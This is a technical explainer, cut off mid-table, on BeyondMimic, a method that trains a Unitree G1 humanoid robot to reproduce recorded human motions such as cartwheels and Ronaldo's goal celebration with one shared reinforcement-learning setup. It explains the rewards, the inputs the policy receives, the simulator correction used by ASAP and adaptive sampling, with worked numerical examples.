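# BeyondMimic: how a Unitree G1 humanoid learns many human motions with one training setup

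## What the robot has to learn, and what "one setup" means

BeyondMimic is a method for training a humanoid robot to reproduce recorded human movements. A team from the University of California, Berkeley and Stanford University developed it on the G1, a humanoid that the Chinese company Unitree sells. The team takes a recording of a person dancing, sprinting or standing on one leg, fits it to the robot's body and trains a neural network in simulation to perform it. That network then controls the physical robot. Other groups had already trained humanoids to perform single stunts, usually by adjusting the training for each one. BeyondMimic used the same training procedure and numerical settings for cartwheels, spin kicks, sprints and slow balances.

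The work exists in several versions, which differ in their data and in some of their results. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) posted the first preprint, *BeyondMimic*, on 11 August 2025. Their revision of 13 November 2025 has a seventh author, Yuman Gao, and a new abstract that adds aerial cartwheels and flip kicks to the list of skills. *Science Robotics* published the peer-reviewed article, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2026), *BeyondMimic*, on 26 August 2026, according to the research index Frontier. By 10 November the same index showed 295 citations, a lot for an article less than three months old. Liao had announced the preprint and the code together, so other groups had already been able to use the work for a year. Figures below come from the August 2025 preprint unless the text names a later version.

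### The robot and the recordings

According to the anonymous notes *learning and ai*, the G1 is about 1.3 m tall, roughly the height of an eight-year-old. It has 29 motorised joints in its legs, waist and arms.

The robot's training starts with motion capture, which film and game studios use to record performers. Cameras or body-worn sensors track a person's movement, and software turns it into a list of body positions, frame by frame. The person no longer has to wear markers. Experiential Technologies used either a markerless system or ordinary video from a single camera for *G1 Moves* (2026), a collection of 60 dance, martial-arts and acrobatic clips for the same robot.

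A recording of human motion does not fit the G1 directly, because the robot's limbs have different proportions and its joints have different ranges and slightly different positions. Engineers therefore convert the recording into joint angles and positions the robot can reach, in a step called retargeting. A common method is inverse kinematics, in which a program computes the joint angles that put the hands and feet where they should be. Copying poses too literally can spoil the contacts a movement depends on, such as a foot on a step or a hand on a box. OmniRetarget, which won two best-paper awards at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026, addresses this by preserving the relations between body, objects and terrain rather than the exact pose, according to IEEE RAS's *Lujie Yang on Teaching Humanoid Robots by Preserving Interactions*.

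Retargeting produces the reference motion, a series of pairs (q, v), where q holds the position and orientation of the robot's body together with all its joint angles, and v holds the corresponding speeds. The reference motion contains no forces. A robot that only drove its joints through the listed angles would soon fall over, because the G1 has 35 independent ways of moving but only 29 motors, one for each joint. The other six describe where the whole body is in space and how it is turned, and no motor acts on them directly. The robot can change them only by pushing against the ground, and once both feet are in the air it can no longer alter the path of its centre of mass.

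Engineers call this property underactuation. In *Assisted exploration of difficult transitions in humanoid motion tracking*, Fu, Su and colleagues (2026) list underactuation and contacts that begin and end abruptly among the reasons why fast movements with many contacts remain hard for humanoids to track. Both limit the situations the robot experiences in training. For example, a robot that always falls during the take-off of a jump never practises the landing. To address this, they apply helpful outside forces to the simulated robot for part of the training and then remove them.

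The recording doesn't include motor commands, so the robot has to learn which commands to send to its 29 motors, many times a second, to reproduce the recorded movement and recover when it strays.

### Reinforcement learning and the simulator

The team finds those commands by reinforcement learning, in which a computer program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the robot's joint angles, speeds and tilt, along with the current point in the reference motion. An *action* is what the program does next, which in BeyondMimic is to set a target angle for each joint, from which the motor controllers compute torques. The *reward* is a number the program receives after each action, and it increases as the robot's body gets closer to the reference. The *policy* is the neural network that computes an action from what the robot senses.

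Training changes the weights of the policy so as to raise the expected total of future rewards,

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The total matters more than any single reward. A policy may do better by departing a little from the recorded pose before a jump if this makes for a clean landing half a second later, and it discovers such trades without anyone programming them. Researchers call the full specification of states, actions, rewards and the rule by which one state follows another a Markov decision process, or MDP.

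Learning this way takes an enormous number of falls, so it happens in a physics simulator, where robots do not break and many copies can practise at once. Experiential Technologies ran 8,192 in parallel for its G1 clips. But the simulator never matches reality exactly. Friction under a real foot differs from the assumed value, a real joint may sit a degree off its calibrated zero, and a real motor has limits that a simple model leaves out. The physical robot also has to estimate its own position and speed from imperfect sensors, while a simulator can supply the exact values. If a policy depends on the simulator's errors, the robot will fall over in the laboratory. Roboticists call the mismatch between simulator and reality the sim-to-real gap, and much of the engineering in BeyondMimic aims to keep it small. In the later version, Liao and colleagues trained entirely in simulation with the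 manufacturer's figures for the robot, without first measuring how the actual machine differed from them.

### From animated characters to hardware

Animated characters learned to move like people well before robots did. Before 2018, reinforcement learning could make simulated figures walk, but they seldom walked like people. That year, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues published DeepMimic, which *Learning to generate pointing gestures in situated embodied conversational agents* credits as the first method of this family to produce human-like motion.

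DeepMimic rewards a simulated character at every step for resembling a recording. According to the survey *Imitation learning for legged robot locomotion*, the reward is a weighted sum of four parts, which compare the pose, the velocities, the positions of the hands and feet, and the centre of mass. Two other techniques made the training work. Each attempt starts at a point sampled from the recording, so the character can practise landing a flip before it has learned to take off. An attempt also ends early once it has gone wrong, so the character doesn't spend training time struggling on the floor. Peng and colleagues demonstrated more than 30 skills, with characters that included a simulated Atlas robot, a Tyrannosaurus and a dragon.

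Both of those later accounts criticize it for needing manual tuning, of the joint controllers and of several settings in the imitation reward. A successor, Adversarial Motion Priors, replaced the explicit comparison with a second neural network that learns to distinguish the character's movement from recorded movement. Liao and colleagues kept DeepMimic's explicit comparison and looked for a form of it that would not need adjusting for each motion.

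Robots lagged behind simulated characters for two reasons. First, simulated characters have effectively unlimited strength and perfect knowledge of where they are, and robots have neither. Second, roboticists mostly wrote rewards by hand for one task at a time. A walking reward might add points for forward speed and subtract points for wasted energy or a dragging foot. It can produce a very robust gait, but it doesn't encourage a humanlike one, and each new skill needs a new reward.

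Liao and colleagues write that imitation first gave legged robots controllers that did one task in one style, such as goalkeeping by a four-legged robot and running and jumping by a two-legged one. On humanoids, much of the human-like movement was limited to the upper body, according to *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility*, the CMU Robotics Institute's article announcing ASAP. ASAP moved the whole body but trained a separate correction to the simulator for each motion. Two other systems, KungfuBot and HuB, relied on careful, hand-designed variation of the simulator for single short clips. This is how the BeyondMimic team describes its competitors, and it had an interest in the contrast. Still, the pattern it points to is that each new movement required some work from an engineer.

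### One setup, many policies

Against this background Liao and colleagues claim "a unified MDP and a single set of hyperparameters". Hyperparameters are the numbers that people fix before training starts, such as the weight of each term in the reward. The claim is narrower than it may sound. Write S for the whole setup and m₁, m₂, … for the reference motions. BeyondMimic's first stage computes

πᵢ = Train(S, mᵢ)

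separately for each i. Twenty motions give twenty neural networks. S stays the same throughout, and only the recording changes. A system with one network for everything would instead compute a single π = Train(S, {m₁, m₂, …}), which is a harder problem, because the same weights must then serve a sprint and a one-legged balance.

| Part of the training | Same for every motion? |
|---|---|
| What the policy senses | Yes, but position and linear speed can be left out |
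| Form of the joint commands; joint stiffness and damping | Yes |
| Reward terms and their weights | Yes, with one optional term for the robot's place in the room |
| Rules for ending an attempt | Yes |
| Rule for choosing where practice starts | Yes, though the choices depend on where the policy fails |
| Random variation of the simulator | Yes |
| Reference motion | No |
| Weights of the trained network | No |
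| Number of training iterations needed | No |

The two options in the table make the setup slightly less "unified." For movements with unusual contacts, such as getting up from the ground, the team either corrected the robot's position estimate with a laser scanner or removed the inputs that depend on that estimate. Strictly, a policy with fewer inputs solves a slightly different MDP. The change depends on what the sensors can measure during the movement and is much smaller than retuning rewards for every clip, but someone still chooses it with a particular motion in mind.

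The shared setup still required some tuning. Liao and colleagues chose the error scales in the reward empirically and set the joint gains by a rule of thumb, then kept those values fixed. The best evidence that the values don't just suit a few favourite clips is a test in a second simulator. The team picked 25 long recordings at random from a set of 40, with at least one from every category, and the resulting policies completed all of them from beginning to end.

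At each moment, a tracking policy receives the joint angles and speeds that the reference motion lists for that moment, and it follows them in the recorded order. It cannot skip ahead or turn left on command. A policy trained on a dance also cannot perform a run from another recording, so the operator has to load a different network. Training a separate policy for each clip is common in the field. Experiential Technologies, for example, trained 60 policies for its 60 clips.

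In August 2025, BeyondMimic judged that early single-network systems such as OmniH2O and HumanPlus could follow many motions on a real humanoid but lost much of the quality that animated characters had. Later systems did better, mainly on slow movements. One called GMT managed some dynamic motions by following relative speeds instead of the robot's path through the room. Training a separate policy for each recording avoids the compromise between unlike motions but requires a new training run each time.

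BeyondMimic produces a single network only after several tracking policies have been trained, when the team distils them into one new model that reproduces their behaviour. News coverage has tended to merge these stages. 商傳媒's *跨校研究推 AI 框架 人形機器人學會高擬真人類動作* (2026), a Taiwanese report of 13 September that relays the technology site Hackster.io, clearly explains that the robot is rewarded for copying accurately and for avoiding twitches, needless collisions and dangerous joint positions. But it then goes directly from the distilled model to 30 motions on the physical robot, so a reader could easily conclude that one network performed them all.

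### Three-minute recordings and short clips

Most of the reference motions come from LAFAN1, a motion-capture dataset that the game company Ubisoft released for animation research. Unitree had already retargeted 40 of the dataset's recordings to the G1. Each lasts about three minutes and is named for its broad category and performer, as in "dance1_subject1". The categories include walking, running, jumping, dancing, fighting, sports, and falling and getting up again.

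These recordings are longer than the clips used in most earlier work on physical robots. One file holds many different movements in a row, so a single policy may have to walk, spin and turn a cartwheel within the same three minutes, with no pause to reset. The difficulty also varies widely, with long stretches of ordinary stepping around a few seconds that most adults could not manage, such as a jump with a full turn in the air. The 25 recordings in the August preprint total roughly an hour and a quarter, and Liao and colleagues used about 2.5 hours for the later version.

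The team also added four short clips from the specialised systems, to allow a direct comparison with methods built around those clips. Two are one-legged balances from HuB, one is a side kick from KungfuBot, and one is Cristiano Ronaldo's goal celebration from ASAP.

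## The Ronaldo celebration: what the policy sees and is rewarded for

Cristiano Ronaldo's goal celebration is a jump with a half turn in the air. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had a Unitree G1 perform it about six months before the first BeyondMimic preprint. They filmed people doing athletic moves, reconstructed the movements from the video and retargeted them to the robot. The BeyondMimic team reused their clip of the celebration.

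The clip is short but contains much of what makes tracking hard. The robot has to leave the floor with the right amount of spin, because it has nothing to push against in flight. It then has to absorb the impact of landing and stay upright while facing the other way.

### Moving the reference to where the robot is

Roboticists call each rigid piece of a robot, such as a forearm or a shin, a body. The reference motion specifies where each body should be in the room at every moment. If the reward compared those positions directly with the robot's, one slip would also lower the reward at later moments. A robot that landed half a metre to one side would have its hands, feet and torso half a metre from their targets, however well it held the pose. To raise its reward again, it would have to hurry across the floor, which would ruin the movement.

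Some drift is inevitable, both on the physical robot and in training, where Liao and colleagues push the simulated robot on purpose. They therefore allow it and reward the robot for keeping the shape of the movement.

They pick one body as the anchor, usually the torso. The anchor's target is its pose in the reference, unchanged. For every other body, the program computes a new target at each time step:

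1. It takes the body's position relative to the anchor in the reference.
2. It turns that offset about the vertical axis by the difference between the robot's heading and the reference heading.
3. It adds the result to a point that has the robot's own x and y coordinates but the anchor's height in the reference.

In symbols, the target position and orientation of body b are

p̂_b = p_Δ + R_Δ (p_b − p_a) and R̂_b = R_Δ R_b,

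where p_b and R_b are the body's position and orientation in the reference, p_a is the anchor's position in the reference, R_Δ is the turn about the vertical axis, and p_Δ is the point from the third step. The program corrects only the heading. If the robot's torso leans ten degrees too far forward, that lean still counts as an error.

Suppose the reference torso is at x = 0, y = 0 and a height of 0.8 m, facing along the x axis. The left hand is 0.4 m to the left of the torso and 0.2 m above it, at (0, 0.4, 1.0). The robot has drifted 0.5 m forward and turned 20 degrees to the left, but its pose is otherwise perfect. Turning the offset by 20 degrees moves the hand's target to

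(0.5 − 0.4 sin 20°, 0.4 cos 20°, 1.0) ≈ (0.36, 0.38, 1.0),

and the robot's hand is already there. Compared with the original target, it would have been 0.36 m off. These errors remain:

| Quantity | Error after the shift |
|---|---|
| Positions and orientations of hands, feet and other shifted bodies | 0 |
| Height and lean of the torso | 0 |
| Position of the torso in the room | 0.5 m |
| Heading of the torso | 20° |
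| Linear velocity, if the robot moves forward at 1 m/s | 0.35 m/s |

The last row follows because BeyondMimic shifts and turns the target poses but leaves the target velocities as they are in the reference, with directions fixed relative to the room. A robot that runs at the right speed but heads 20 degrees off course therefore has the wrong velocity. The error grows with speed, so heading matters more in a sprint than in a jump on the spot.

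The targets keep the reference height so that a policy can't get a perfect score without jumping. If they sank with the robot, it could get one by matching the reference poses while keeping its feet on the floor. With the height fixed, a robot that stays down while the reference rises 20 cm has every target 20 cm above the corresponding body.

The reward encourages the half turn less strongly. Since the targets turn with the robot, a policy that jumped straight up without turning could still hold its hands and feet exactly where the shifted reference puts them. Other parts of the reward, mainly the angular velocity term, have to encourage the turn.

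The program compares only some of the robot's bodies, because many sit close together and tracking them all would add little. Unitree has adapted HybridRobotics' *BeyondMimic Motion Tracking Code*, the public version of the training software, for its own library. *モーショントラッキング設定(tracking_env_cfg.py)*, a Japanese guide to that version, lists 14 target bodies. They are the pelvis and torso, a hip, knee and ankle body for each leg, and a shoulder, elbow and wrist body for each arm. *VIRGO* (2026), a later system for whole-body interaction with objects, also tracks 14 bodies.

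### What the policy receives

The policy runs 50 times a second. Each time, it receives a single list of numbers about the present moment. For a robot with 29 joints, the list has 160 entries:

| Input | Entries |
|---|---|
| Joint angles and joint speeds in the reference | 58 |
| Error in the anchor's position and orientation | 9 |
| Linear and angular velocity of the robot's root, the pelvis | 6 |
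| The robot's own joint angles | 29 |
| The robot's own joint speeds | 29 |
| The policy's last action | 29 |

Liao and colleagues intend the joint values in the first row to identify the current point in the celebration, such as the crouch before take-off or the moment of landing, rather than to serve as instructions. The reward compares where the robot's body parts end up with where they are in the reference. It never compares joint angles, so the policy can bend a knee further than the reference does if that makes for a better landing.

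Gao and colleagues used a simpler time signal, a single number that rises from 0 at the start of the motion to 1 at the end. For one short clip, this number and the joint values serve much the same purpose. In a recording of several minutes, though, the number changes very slowly, and the joint values also describe roughly what the body should be doing. Liao and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two signals, so it is unclear how much the choice matters.

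The anchor error gives the policy nine numbers that describe how the robot has drifted from the reference. Three are the position error. The other six are the first two columns of the orientation error's rotation matrix, which are enough to determine the third. The anchor error also serves as a balance sensor, because the reference torso's tilt is known and the difference between the reference and the robot shows how far the robot is leaning.

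In the drift example above, the policy still receives the 0.5 m and 20 degrees of drift as input, even though the targets for the robot's hands and feet have moved with the robot. The robot can take a slightly longer step during the run-up and gradually correct the drift. When the team leaves out the position error and the linear velocity, the policy's input has 154 entries.

The last action gives the policy some information about the forces already acting on the robot, because the policy's target angles work more like torque commands than poses the joints are supposed to reach. The reasons for this relate to joint stiffness.

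BeyondMimic's policy is unusual in receiving no history beyond that last action. Many controllers for legged robots receive several past time steps, from which a network can infer things no sensor measures directly, such as a slippery floor or a weak motor. The ASAP policy received the last five time steps. *SuperMimic* (2026), which otherwise follows BeyondMimic's formulation, uses the last ten observations and ten future frames of the reference instead of BeyondMimic's single current frame. Using one time step keeps the network's task simple, but the policy can only react to a disturbance after it happens, because it has no future reference frames and no record of how the last landing went.

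### The critic gets extra information

Training involves a second network. The policy, or *actor*, chooses the actions, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. After each action, the training algorithm compares the result with the critic's estimate:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received, V(s) is the critic's estimate before the action, V(s′) is its estimate afterwards, and γ discounts later rewards. A positive A means that the action turned out better than expected, and the algorithm makes it more likely in future. This matters for a jump, because the reward for a good push-off comes mostly after the landing. A well-trained critic raises its estimate as soon as the robot leaves the floor properly, so the policy gets useful feedback without waiting.

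The robot needs the critic only during training, so the critic can use information that the policy lacks. This arrangement is called an asymmetric actor-critic. In BeyondMimic, the critic receives everything the policy does, plus the position and orientation of every body relative to the anchor. Liao and colleagues add these inputs to make training more efficient. The joint angles already determine where each body is, but providing the positions and orientations directly saves the critic from having to learn the robot's geometry before it can estimate how far a hand is from its target.

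In ASAP, the critic received the global positions in the reference and the robot's linear velocity. The policy received neither, so the physical robot could perform the celebration without estimating its position in the room. BeyondMimic's policy, with its full set of inputs, depends on that estimate, and this dependence causes some of its failures on hardware.

### Scoring the pose

The reward has four main terms, one each for the positions, orientations, linear velocities and angular velocities of the target bodies. Each has the form

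r = exp(−ē / σ²),

where ē is the squared error averaged over the target bodies and σ is the size of error at which the score drops to about 0.37. A perfect match scores 1 and a hopeless one scores almost 0. The total reward is the sum of the terms minus three penalties.

The values below come from the same guide to Unitree's version of the code. Other projects that reuse the reward give matching ones.

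| What the reward measures | σ or threshold | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Body positions, against the shifted targets | 0.3 m | 1 |
| Body orientations, against the turned targets | 0.4 rad (23°) | 1 |
| Linear velocities of the bodies | 1 m/s | 1 |
| Angular velocities of the bodies | 3.14 rad/s (180° per second) | 1 |
| Position of the anchor in the room (optional) | 0.3 m | 0.5 |
| Orientation of the anchor (optional) | 0.4 rad (23°) | 0.5 |
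| Joint angles beyond their soft limits | none | −10 |
| Change from one action to the next | none | −0.1 |
| Unwanted contact, per body | 1 newton | −0.1 |

The position term uses σ = 0.3 m. If every body is 0.1 m from its target, the term is exp(−0.01/0.09), or about 0.89. At 0.3 m it is 0.37, and at 0.6 m it is 0.02. The curve is steepest at an error of about 0.21 m, where a small improvement adds the most reward. When the error is already small, removing the last few centimetres adds little reward, so the policy has little incentive to sacrifice balance for accuracy. The curve is also almost flat at large errors. A robot that is 0.9 m off gains almost no reward by improving to 0.8 m, so training from such positions would be mostly wasted.

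The program averages the squared errors across the 14 bodies before it applies the exponential, which increases the penalty when only one limb is wrong. If one hand is 0.6 m out of place and the other 13 bodies are perfect, the average squared error is 0.36/14, and the term falls from 1 to 0.75. If the program scored each body separately and averaged the scores, the term would fall only to 0.93. The larger penalty suits a movement that people recognise by its pose.

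With the optional anchor terms, perfect tracking scores 5 points at each moment. The robot that drifted 0.5 m and turned 20 degrees, moving at 1 m/s, still scores about 4.15. It gets the full score for the positions and orientations of its limbs, but loses about 0.11 on linear velocity and 0.74 on the two anchor terms. It would score roughly 2.7 if the targets were not shifted. Shifting them leaves the robot a moderate incentive to return to the planned path but removes most of the pressure to do so at once.

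The same arithmetic applies to the reward for Ronaldo's half turn. If the turn takes half a second, the bodies rotate at 2π radians per second on average. A robot that jumps without turning is off by that full amount, so its angular velocity term drops to exp(−4), or about 0.02. It also ends up facing the wrong way, so it loses the 0.5 points for the anchor's orientation at every step until it turns round. Without the angular velocity term, the policy would gain much less reward by spinning.

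### Three penalties

The three penalties discourage behaviour that causes problems on a physical robot but not in simulation. *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a later motion-tracking system, writes out all three with the same weights.

The joint-limit penalty adds up how far each joint goes beyond its soft limit, in radians, and multiplies the sum by 10. It is by far the harshest of the three. An overshoot of 0.05 radians, about three degrees, in one joint subtracts half a point.

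The action penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared changes in each entry of the policy's output since the previous step. If all 29 entries change by 0.2, the penalty is about 0.12. Squaring makes one large change add more to the penalty than several small ones with the same total. The policy can still move the robot fast, but the penalty discourages commands that jump back and forth, which would make a real robot shake.

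The contact penalty subtracts 0.1 for each part of the robot with a contact force above 1 newton, except the ankles and wrists, since feet and hands have to touch things. Liao and colleagues describe it as a penalty for self-collision. *ContactMimic* (2026), which uses the reward to train robots to handle objects, describes it as a penalty for touching the terrain. If the second description is right, a knee on the floor also subtracts 0.1, which is small enough that a policy can still learn to crawl.

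The self-collision penalty also discourages an exploit that *SuperMimic* describes. During training, the algorithm adds random variation to the actions, which makes the limbs shake slightly and lowers the velocity score. When the reference motion brings two body parts close together without touching, a policy can press them against each other, which reduces the shaking and raises the score. *SuperMimic* still removes the penalty from its version of the reward.

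Liao and colleagues kept the list short because every extra penalty can conflict with the tracking terms. ASAP's first training stage used 17 terms, including separate rewards for the feet and for joint angles, and penalties for slipping and for the orientation of the feet. Some of those terms help a robot that stands and walks but would probably hinder a cartwheel, so a single reward for all motions has to avoid terms that assume the robot is on its feet.

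Unitree's version adds two very small penalties, for joint acceleration and torque, that the preprint does not list. Other projects also change some of the values. *ContactMimic* raises the action penalty to 0.15, and *SuperMimic* lowers the joint-limit penalty from 10 to 2. *TaskNPoint* (2026), which teaches a humanoid to hit a backhand, sets the weight on the anchor's position to zero. But *TaskNPoint*, *ContactMimic* and *VIRGO* all keep BeyondMimic's four values of σ for the body terms. Because these projects have different aims and motions, this is decent evidence that the σ values are not finely tuned to BeyondMimic's own clips. It is weaker evidence that they are the best values, since teams often keep a default that works.

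### When an attempt ends

The program stops an attempt when the robot has fallen or lost track of the motion, and starts a new one. *モーショントラッキング設定(tracking_env_cfg.py)* gives three conditions besides the time limit:

- the torso is more than 0.25 m above or below its reference height
- the torso's tilt differs from the reference by more than a threshold of 0.8
- an ankle or wrist is more than 0.25 m above or below its reference height

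The guide treats the 0.8 as an angle in radians, about 45 degrees. *VICAR* (2026), whose setup follows BeyondMimic's, describes it as an error in projected gravity, the direction of gravity as measured from the torso. That fits the preprint better, because Liao and colleagues ignore heading in this rule, and turning on the spot does not change that direction. If the program compares only the vertical component, an upright robot has to tip by about 78 degrees, rather than 45, before the attempt ends.

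None of the rules concerns horizontal position, so the drifted robot in the example can continue for the rest of the clip. The rules do stop a robot that stays on the floor while the reference torso rises more than 0.25 m.

Stopping an attempt early already penalizes the robot, because every step can earn up to 5 points and an attempt that ends at take-off misses all the points for the landing. BeyondMimic adds no separate penalty for failing, whereas ASAP included one with a weight of −200. The rules for stopping early also keep the robot near the part of the reward curve where improvement noticeably raises the reward.

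Strict rules can keep a policy from learning to jump, however. Gao and colleagues found that a policy learning to jump often failed early, then learned to stay on the ground to avoid the penalties of a bad landing. They started with a tolerance of 1.5 m and tightened it to 0.3 m during training, so that the policy could learn to balance before it had to be accurate. BeyondMimic uses fixed thresholds from the start. Both systems follow DeepMimic by starting attempts at different points in the motion.

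Later projects differ in how strict they are. *SuperMimic* drops the rule about wrists and ankles. *HoloMotion-2* replaces the height rules with a 0.5 m limit on each tracked body's error in any direction.

### ASAP's correction to the simulator

ASAP and BeyondMimic differ most in what happens after this training. In ASAP, Gao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA found that their policies could follow the motions on a real G1, but not well. They blamed the sim-to-real gap and used recordings from the robot to reduce it.

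First they ran the policies on the physical robot and recorded its movements with a motion-capture system and its own sensors. Then they replayed the same commands in the simulator, where the robot moved differently. They trained a second network to make up the difference. This *delta action model*, written π^Δ, receives the robot's state s and the command a, and adds a correction to the command before the simulator acts on it:

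s′ = f(s, a + π^Δ(s, a)),

where f is the simulator and s′ is the next state. The network learned by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer s′ came to what the real robot had done and a penalty for large corrections. Gao and colleagues then froze it and continued to train the original policy in the corrected simulator. The robot ran the resulting policy without the correction.

Suppose the simulated motors are stronger than the real ones, so the simulated robot jumps while the real one barely leaves the floor. The delta action model learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot fails the same way. When training resumes, the policy has to learn to jump with weaker legs, as it must on the real robot.

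Gao and colleagues trained policies in one simulator and treated another as the real world, using 43 motions in three groups of difficulty. For the hardest group in the simulator Genesis, the learned correction reduced the average error in the bodies' positions from 175 mm to 129 mm. They also tested whether the correction helped only by making the policy more robust, as random noise would. Training with random changes to the commands helped somewhat, but the error stayed at 150 mm or more, compared with 126 mm with the learned correction.

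On hardware, Gao and colleagues had to scale the idea down. Correcting all 23 joints they controlled would have needed more than 400 recorded clips, but fast movements overheated the motors, and two G1 robots broke during data collection. They instead corrected only four ankle joints, which needed 100 clips. The ankles were a sensible choice because the G1 moves them through a mechanical linkage that simulators model poorly.

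They compared the policies before and after correction on a kick, which was among the motions they had recorded, and on LeBron James's "Silencer" celebration, which was not.

| Motion on the real G1 | Error in the room, before → after | Error relative to the robot's root, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Kick | 61.2 → 50.2 mm | 43.5 → 40.1 mm |
| "Silencer" | 159 → 112 mm | 55.3 → 47.5 mm |

The first column of errors includes drift across the floor, and the second mostly reflects the shape of the pose. The correction therefore helped the robot stay in the right place more than it improved the pose. BeyondMimic's reward uses an anchor to separate these two kinds of error.

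Liao and colleagues object that ASAP's motion-specific corrections tend to overfit to the particular short clip, meaning the network learns the errors of one performance instead of the properties of the robot. The worry is reasonable because a hundred recordings of a few movements cover very little of what a humanoid can do.

But the objection does not match ASAP's own account. Gao and colleagues trained the ankle correction on several motions together, and its largest absolute gain came on the celebration, which was not in its training data. They also compared it with a network that directly predicts the error in the simulator's next state, and found that this network overfit and its errors built up over time. They argue that correcting the commands generalises better because the simulator still applies its own physics to whatever the network adds. Their hardware evidence is a single unseen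 motion, so the question is far from settled, but Liao and colleagues offer no experiment to support the opposite view.

The better argument against ASAP is that it requires a motion-capture laboratory and many runs on the physical robot, and those runs can break hardware. BeyondMimic performed the same celebration without any of this.

The G1 also performed the celebration five times in a row, with an operator restarting the motion by hand each time. Liao and colleagues saw no loss of stability or tracking quality, and note that earlier work had shown such motions only once. Repetition is a harder test than a single video because the robot starts each jump with any errors left from the last landing, and because a single video may show the only attempt that worked.

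Five runs is a small sample, though, and a policy that succeeded only 55% of the time would still complete all five about once in twenty tries. Gao and colleagues ran each of five other motions 30 times on the real robot to collect data. We also cannot compare the accuracy of the two celebrations, because ASAP's hardware measurements cover the kick and the "Silencer" but not the Ronaldo jump, and Liao and colleagues give no error in millimetres for their five runs. Those runs do show that the celebration does not require a corrected simulator. An ankle correction might still make a BeyondMimic policy more accurate, but neither team tested the combination.

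## A cartwheel inside a three-minute dance: practising the hard seconds

The LAFAN1 recording dance1_subject1 is a dance of about three minutes that includes a cartwheel. Liao and colleagues trained one policy by starting practice at uniformly random moments in the dance, and after 30,000 training iterations the robot still failed at the cartwheel. They trained another with adaptive sampling, which starts practice more often in the parts of a motion where the policy has been failing. That policy completed the whole dance after 8,000 iterations.

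### Why random starting points fail on long recordings

As in DeepMimic, attempts start at different moments of the recording. The simulator gives the robot the recorded pose and speeds for the starting moment, plus a small random disturbance. Many earlier systems, including ASAP, were equally likely to start at any moment.

That works for a clip like Ronaldo's celebration, where most attempts include the jump or the landing. In a 180-second recording, if each attempt lasts at most ten seconds, only about one in eighteen can include a given second of the cartwheel. The others mostly practise steps that the policy can already do. The algorithm updates the network from all the attempts together, so the cartwheel has little influence on each update.

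Adaptive sampling uses failures during training to find the hard seconds, so the rule stays the same for every recording. An engineer could instead cut out the cartwheel and train on it separately, or set the program by hand to start there more often, but either would bring back the motion-by-motion work that BeyondMimic tries to avoid.

*Learning a Single Policy for Diverse Behaviors on a Quadrupedal Robot* describes an earlier policy that learned to walk, jump, sit and lie down from many reference motions. Its training balanced mastered behaviours against unmastered ones, so that the policy could concentrate on hard skills without losing the easy ones. BeyondMimic applies the same principle to the individual seconds of one long recording.

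### From failures to starting points

Liao and colleagues divide the recording into one-second bins, about 180 for the dance. For each bin, the program counts attempts and failures, which are attempts that the stopping rules ended early. It then divides failures by attempts to get a failure rate, because a bin that was practised more would otherwise collect more failures even if the policy did no worse there.

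A few unlucky attempts can make the rate jump, so the program smooths it with an exponential moving average:

f ← (1 − β) f + β × (latest failure rate),

where f is the smoothed rate and β is a small number. UniLab, another codebase with a sampler of this kind, sets β to 0.001 by default. An old result then keeps half its influence for about 700 updates.

The program also has to give weight to the seconds before a failure. A robot that collapses halfway through a cartwheel may have gone wrong a second earlier, when it put a hand down in the wrong place or started with too little speed. If practice always began halfway through, the robot would start with its hands already in position and never practise getting them there. The program therefore adds up the failure rates of a bin and the bins after it, with less weight on the later ones:

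w_s = f_s + d f_{s+1} + d² f_{s+2} + … + d^{K−1} f_{s+K−1}.

Here f_s is the smoothed failure rate of bin s, K is the number of bins in the sum, and d is a decay factor between 0 and 1. Liao and colleagues write this decay factor as γ in their text and α in their equation. Dividing each w_s by the total over all bins gives probabilities p_s that add up to 1.

The last step mixes in some uniform sampling:

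p′_s = λ/B + (1 − λ) p_s,

where B is the number of bins and λ is the uniform share. The same network weights produce every second of the dance, so an update that improves the cartwheel can spoil a step the policy learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. With the uniform share, the robot continues to practise the easy seconds, and if one of them gets worse, the new failures raise its probability again.

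Suppose a recording has five bins and the policy fails only in the fourth, with a smoothed failure rate of 0.8. With d = 0.8, K = 3 and λ = 0.1, the calculation gives:

| Bin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate f_s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Weighted sum w_s | 0 | 0.512 | 0.640 | 0.800 | 0 |
| Probability p_s | 0 | 0.262 | 0.328 | 0.410 | 0 |
| Final probability p′_s | 0.020 | 0.256 | 0.315 | 0.389 | 0.020 |

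About 96% of attempts now start in the fourth second or the two before it. The fifth second gets only its uniform share, because an attempt that starts after the hard moment gives no practice at it.

The 0.8 cancels out when the program divides by the total, so the starting probabilities would be the same if the policy failed only 10% of the time in the fourth second and never in the others. The probabilities depend on how the seconds' failure rates compare, so practice stays concentrated on the worst second until its failure rate approaches that of the rest.

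In the 180-second dance, the same settings and a single failing second would put about 90% of starts in three bins, compared with 1.7% under uniform sampling. The gain is smaller for shorter clips, because uniform sampling already starts near the hard moment fairly often.

Liao and colleagues give no values for d, K or λ in their description of the sampler. UniLab's defaults are 0.8 for the decay and 0.1 for the uniform share, but its kernel length K is 1, so the sum contains only f_s and earlier seconds get no extra weight. Other systems do take earlier seconds into account. *X-WBC* (2026), on a controller for several types of humanoid, uses a window of four seconds before recent failures. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) adjusts each interval's probability according to whether it attributes a failure to that interval.

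The preprint is also unclear about which bin records a failure. The phrase "episodes and failures starting in Bin s" could mean that the program counts a failure in the second where the attempt began. The backward weighting makes more sense if the program counts it in the second where it happened.

### With and without adaptive sampling

Liao and colleagues trained policies for five motions with and without adaptive sampling and counted the iterations until each policy converged. In each iteration, the simulated robots gather a batch of experience, and the learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), uses it to update the networks. A policy had converged when it completed the entire motion in the second simulator, MuJoCo.

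| Motion | Uniform sampling | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Ronaldo celebration | 3,000 | 1,500 |
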